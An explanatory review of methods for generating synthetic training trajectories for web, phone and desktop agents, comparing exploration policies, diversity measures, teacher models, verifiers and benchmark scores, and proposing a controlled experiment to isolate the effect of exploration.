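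Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled demonstrations by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the errors, the label described the agent as putting a cool tomato in the fridge, when it had cooled the tomato and kept holding it. Labeling was also easier than it would be on the open web, because the labeler chose from a fixed set of goal templates. They warn that outside such benchmarks, an unintended goal may have little value to the user or even be malicious, and suggest scoring goals for usefulness and filtering out harmful ones.

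A failed refund attempt can't supply the missing example of a completed refund. If the agent only got as far as the order history, the accurate new label is "Open the order history". The trajectory can still be paired with the original instruction to teach a reward model that opening the order history is not a refund.

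## Does wider exploration produce better agents?

Whether wider exploration makes a better agent depends partly on how researchers measure width, because an explorer can visit twice as many pages of a shop and still never complete a refund. Most researchers count distinct URLs, group the instructions by intent, or calculate how far apart the instructions are in meaning.

### Three ways to measure width

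Explorer's dataset covers 49,000 URLs and Go-Browse's covers 100, but the two figures count different things. Pahuja and colleagues took nearly all of their URLs from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, and a table in their paper lists the 49,000 as websites, so the figure seems to count the addresses where episodes began, not the pages the agents opened afterward. Gandhi and Neubig count the pages from which they explored, 20 on each of five websites. If they counted websites, their total would be five. URL counts also don't show whether an agent submitted a returns form or only opened it.

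The perplexity that Murty and colleagues calculated for NNetNav's intents depends on how evenly the instructions are spread. If p_i is the share of instructions with intent i, then

perplexity = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally common intents have a perplexity of 4. If one of them makes up 70% of the instructions and the others 10% each, the perplexity falls to 2.6. The self-hosted websites averaged 21 intents and a perplexity of 13.5, compared with 25 intents and 16.2 for the live ones. Perplexity is about 65% of the number of intents in both cases, so the instructions were spread about as evenly across intents on the live sites as on the self-hosted ones. The live sites score higher mainly because GPT-4o found more intents there.

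The perplexity depends on how finely GPT-4o divides the instructions into intents. If it split every intent into two equally common ones, such as dividing product search into search by name and search by price, the perplexity would double without any new data. The perplexities of two datasets are comparable only if the same list of intents is used for both.

Sun and colleagues measured the diversity of OS-Genesis data with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. They averaged the cosine distance between instructions, which for two vectors u and v is

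d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. OS-Genesis had the highest average distance of the synthetic datasets compared, both on phones and on the web.

The average distance between instructions can be high even if a dataset contains very few kinds of task. Suppose half the instructions in a large dataset are about utensil organizers and half are about driving directions, with a distance of 0.8 between the two topics and 0 within each. The average is 0.4. A dataset with ten equally common topics, each 0.4 from the others, averages only 0.36. Rare tasks also barely affect the average. If one instruction in 1,000 is about returning a parcel, only about 0.2% of the pairs include it.

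Sun and colleagues also applied the measure to the individual steps of the trajectories. Human demonstrations had diverse instructions, but their steps were less diverse than those in the OS-Genesis data, which Sun and colleagues attribute to people relying on familiar actions. Agents trained on the human demonstrations performed better on average, even though the steps were less varied. Some of the variety in the OS-Genesis steps may have come from detours.

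None of the three measures shows what share of users' tasks a dataset covers, because nobody has a full list of those tasks. Even an official manual, like the DingTalk one used in the test of *SEE*, doesn't show how often people need each function.

### Training on the websites where the agent will work

The NNetNav experiments show that the choice of training websites affects how well an agent performs. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on demonstrations from the five WebArena sites, from 15 live sites, and from all 20. The WebVoyager scores cover 13 of the 15 live sites.

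| Training websites | Demonstrations | WebArena (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| WebArena | 4,695 | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Live | 5,577 | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 10,272 | 14.9 | 34.1 |

Each agent beat the other on the benchmark whose sites supplied its training data, so the larger number of websites, 15 live sites, did not produce the better agent on both benchmarks. Much of the improvement still carried over to the other benchmark. Training on WebArena sites produced 77% of the gain on WebVoyager that training on live sites did, and training on live sites produced 56% of the gain on WebArena that training on WebArena sites did. As with NNetNav's self-training, some of this shared gain may come from learning the action format.

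The agent trained on all 20 sites did slightly worse on each benchmark than the agent trained only on matching sites. It completed about 11 fewer of WebArena's 812 tasks and six fewer of WebVoyager's 557. These differences could be due to chance. Still, it trained on all of the other agents' examples, for the same two passes, so nearly doubling the data with unrelated websites brought no benefit.

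Training on extra websites could hurt an agent's performance. On WebArena's map site, the agent completed 15.6% of tasks after training on WebArena sites and 10.9% after training on all 20 sites. Murty and colleagues point out that Google Maps, one of the live sites, can handle loosely worded searches, while WebArena's map needs more careful queries. An agent that learned to search on Google Maps may type queries that are too loose for WebArena's map.

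They also suggest that demonstrations from one site can improve results on related sites, citing better results on GitHub, ESPN and Apple when the live data included WebArena demonstrations. GitHub resembles WebArena's code-hosting site, but its improvement from 17.1% to 19.5% is consistent with solving one more task out of 41. ESPN has no obvious counterpart in WebArena.

Matching data did not always help. On Hugging Face, the agent trained only on WebArena completed 30.2% of tasks, and the one trained on live sites, including Hugging Face itself, completed 18.6%. Overall, adding data from the tested site's own group improved results on 14 of 18 sites, according to the table in the paper. (The text says 13.)

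### When more data stops helping

Pahuja and colleagues trained Phi-3.5V, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a quarter, half and all of the *Explorer* training trajectories. Performance on Mind2Web-Live improved rapidly with the first quarter of the data. More data brought gradual gains, and the rate of fully completed tasks rose more slowly than the rate of completed steps. With all the data, the model completed 18.1% of the 83 accessible tasks, up from 2.4% before this training.

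They describe this as an effect of data scale, but the experiment changed the number of websites along with the number of trajectories. The training set has about 30,000 trajectories and the original dataset averages fewer than two per website, so a random quarter must leave out most of the sites. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare 7,500 trajectories from 7,500 sites with 7,500 from 500 sites.

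When Sun and colleagues trained agents on increasing numbers of OS-Genesis trajectories, AndroidWorld scores generally rose and then leveled off. They attribute the plateau to the limited capacity of the trained models, the limited space that the program explored, and GPT-4o's limited ability to turn instructions into complete trajectories.

If limited exploration were holding performance back, adding trajectories from new apps would help more than adding the same number from familiar ones. If GPT-4o were the limit, having a stronger model attempt the same instructions would improve performance. Sun and colleagues tried neither, so a shortage of new tasks may explain why performance leveled off, but their results don't show that it does.

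### How much depends on the teacher

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, from April 2026, directly compares teachers, the stronger models whose trajectories are used to train small student models. The paper calls its own pipeline "grounded", meaning that the task exists before the trajectory.

Gemini 3 Pro, the main teacher, explores six self-hosted sites (the usual five plus a copy of Wikipedia) 250 times each, with different personas and up to 20 steps per exploration. It writes two tasks from each exploration, each with a hint describing what success should look like. For example, for a task about replying to a forum post, the hint is that the user's comment should appear on the page.

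The teacher then attempts each task on a freshly reset site, without the persona, the exploration record or the hint. It also verifies the resulting trajectories, this time with the hint. Of roughly 3,000 trajectories, 2,322 passed. Training on those 2,322 raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on 381 WebArena test tasks from 31.0% to 41.5%.

The training also helped on unfamiliar software. On WorkArena's basic tasks, which use the business platform ServiceNow, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, or 60 more tasks out of 330. Of the additional successes, 35 were catalog orders, which resemble purchases in WebArena's shop. The agent still completed only one of 60 list-filtering tasks. Exploring six sites can therefore teach skills that are useful on other sites, but some skills transfer much better than others.

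The researchers compared three Gemini models as teachers by training another student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on their successful trajectories. The Gemini models apparently attempted the same tasks. The trajectory counts below are calculated from their success rates on 500 tasks per site.

| Teacher | Successful trajectories | On the map site | Student on WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,320 | 390 | 36.2 |
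| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,740 | 227 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050 | 82 | 24.9 |

*Structured Distillation* concludes that teacher quality was the most important factor it studied. The amount of data probably explains only a small part of the 11.3-point gap between the first and last students. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-9B, reducing the number of trajectories from 2,322 to 1,430 lowered the score by 1.3 points, and reducing it to 715 lowered the score by 4.5.

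But a weaker teacher also narrows the range of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied about a fifth as many map trajectories as Gemini 3 Pro, and the map tasks it completed were probably the easier ones. Cutting the data at random, as in the test with Qwen3.5-9B, leaves the mix of tasks roughly unchanged. Part of the apparent effect of teacher quality may therefore come from task coverage. Training each student only on the tasks that all three teachers completed would separate the two effects.

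The teacher's written reasoning also had a large effect on the student's score. With a larger thinking budget, Gemini 3 Pro still completed between 64% and 79% of the tasks on each site, but Qwen3.5-9B reached only 24.4% after training on the resulting data. It scored higher without any training, even though the data covered nearly as many tasks. The researchers suspect that the teacher reasoned more internally and wrote less of its reasoning down. Removing the reasoning from the original data lowered the student's score from 41.5% to 33.6%, and cutting off each block of reasoning after 250 characters lowered it to 26.8%.

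This could matter for retroactive pipelines such as NNetNav, where a model writes new reasons for the actions afterward. If the quality of those reasons affects the student as much as it did here, a comparison of two exploration policies could end up measuring how well each pipeline's reasons explain its clicks.

Verification had a smaller effect. Training on all the trajectories, including the failed ones, lowered the score from 41.5% to 37.0%. When trained on 600 trajectories, the student scored 37.8% if the verifier had used hints and 35.4% if it had not.

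Removing the hints changed the verdict on 632 of 2,968 trajectories. In 144 cases, the verifier had accepted the trajectory with the hint and rejected it without. The paper calls these false positives that the hints helped catch, but they can't be, because the verifier accepted them when it had the hint. The other 488 trajectories must have been rejected with the hint and accepted without it, so any false positives that the hints caught would be among those. Retroactive pipelines have to do without such hints, which may be a disadvantage.

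The study has several limits:

- All the teachers are Gemini models.
- There was no test without personas.
- Nobody compared the verifier's decisions with human judgments, so its rate of false acceptances is unknown.
- The exploration policy never varied, and the researchers left training the same student on NNetNav data to future work.

Teacher quality therefore mattered more than the other factors in the study, but exploration was not one of them.

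### Where benchmark scores stand

When Gandhi and Neubig published Go-Browse in June 2025, its score of 21.7% on WebArena was the best result for an open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By April 2026, Qwen3.5-9B completed 30.2% of the same 812 tasks without any extra training and 42.1% after training in the *Structured Distillation* experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 53.8% of the 381 test tasks. OpAgent, a system that combines several agents, had reached 71.6% on the public leaderboard, compared with 78% for humans.

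Desktop scores have risen too. The larger AutoPlay model scored 14.5% on OSWorld in 2025. The OS-Helix model scored 66.44% in 2026, but on the revised OSWorld-Verified, and it could also use code.

OS-Genesis, HATS and AutoPlay report AndroidWorld scores of 17% to 38%, all for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2024 and early 2025. These scores are useful for comparing ways of collecting data, but they don't indicate what the best phone agents can do. Stronger general models have appeared since April 2026, so the best scores on all three benchmarks are probably higher now.

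### Why scores from different papers don't line up

The most obvious problem with comparing final scores is that the agents start from different base models. The trained Qwen3.5-9B scored almost twice as high as the Go-Browse agent on WebArena, but training added 11.9 points to its score and 13.4 to Go-Browse's, so the gap existed before either model was trained on synthetic data. The same data can also help one model much more than another. Training on Explorer data raised the number of completed Mind2Web-Live tasks from 2 to 15 for Phi-3.5V, but only from 12 to 16 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

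The model that collects the trajectories can matter as much as the exploration policy. In the teacher comparison, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the student's score by 9.2 points, about three times Go-Browse's lead over NNetNav. Those two datasets also came from different models. NNetNav's released data came from Llama-3.1-70B, while Go-Browse's came from Claude and other models.

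The verifiers also differ. NNetNav's verifier reads short descriptions of what each action changed, while Go-Browse uses a vision-language model as the judge. If one verifier accepts more failed attempts, the better exploration policy could still produce the worse training set.

A fair budget is also hard to define. ANCHOR collected 1,777 successful desktop trajectories at an average of $0.47 each, or about $835 in total, while Go-Browse collected 9,504 for $976. But ANCHOR's trajectories are longer, averaging 17.24 steps, so its dataset contains about 31,000 steps, compared with about 39,000 in Go-Browse's. Which pipeline looks more efficient depends on whether researchers count trajectories, steps or successful long tasks.

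NNetNav, OS-Genesis, Go-Browse and the *Structured Distillation* pipeline also collect data on the WebArena websites that they later use for testing. The test tasks are new to the agent, but it has already seen the sites' menus, products and user accounts. This setup favors a policy that explores a few sites thoroughly over one that, like Explorer, visits thousands of sites briefly.

The same model can get very different scores in different papers, even without further training. For GPT-4o on WebArena, Sun and colleagues report 16.25%, *HATS* reports 22.82% on three of the sites, *Structured Distillation* reports 31.5%, and Gandhi and Neubig report 38%. The papers use different tasks, prompts and descriptions of the page. The released OS-Genesis weights for the smaller InternVL2 model scored 15.18% on AndroidWorld in the original paper but 11.30% in *HATS*. When a paper compares its method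 with a score copied from another paper, the method's lead may come entirely from differences in how the agents were tested.

Rerunning the earlier method under the same conditions helps, but the result then depends on how faithfully the researchers rebuild it. ANCHOR did not use earlier pipelines as direct baselines because they targeted phones and websites instead of desktops. It used its own desktop adaptation of the earlier ideas, and a poor score could reflect the adaptation more than the ideas.

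### A comparison that would isolate exploration

A clean experiment would change only the rule that picks the explorer's actions. Policies that need a model to choose actions would all use the same one, with the same information about users and websites. The labeler, verifier, method for rewriting reasons, starting state of each website, base model and training settings would also stay the same. If the experiment re-executed one policy's trajectories, it would re-execute the other's too.

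To compare exploration policies, researchers could give each one the same budget for model calls and browser actions, including those spent on rejected episodes. They could then train two agents per policy. Training the first on all the data the policy produced would show how good an agent the policy can produce within the budget. Training the second on a fixed number of steps would show whether one policy's data is more useful per step. Testing on both explored and unexplored websites would show whether an agent had learned skills or the layout of particular sites. Researchers could measure coverage as the share of user tasks that the data includes, using a list written before exploration began.

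The experiment would also need many test tasks. If two agents each complete about 20% of 812 tasks, their scores must differ by about 3.9 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 226 tasks, the difference must be about 7.4 points. Comparing the agents task by task can lower these thresholds, but random differences between training runs add uncertainty, so each policy needs several runs.

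No experiment on these pipelines meets all the conditions. NNetNav's controlled experiment changed the labeling and pruning along with the exploration. OS-Wizard's tree and separate rollouts covered different mixes of applications. Gandhi and Neubig didn't train any agents in their test of starting pages.

The *SynWeaver* test that replaced the map with a random walk came closest to isolating the effect of exploration, because the later stages stayed the same. With the random walk, the agent completed ten fewer of the 226 tasks, a drop of 4.4 points. This is the most direct evidence that better exploration produces a better agent, but a difference of that size could still be chance.
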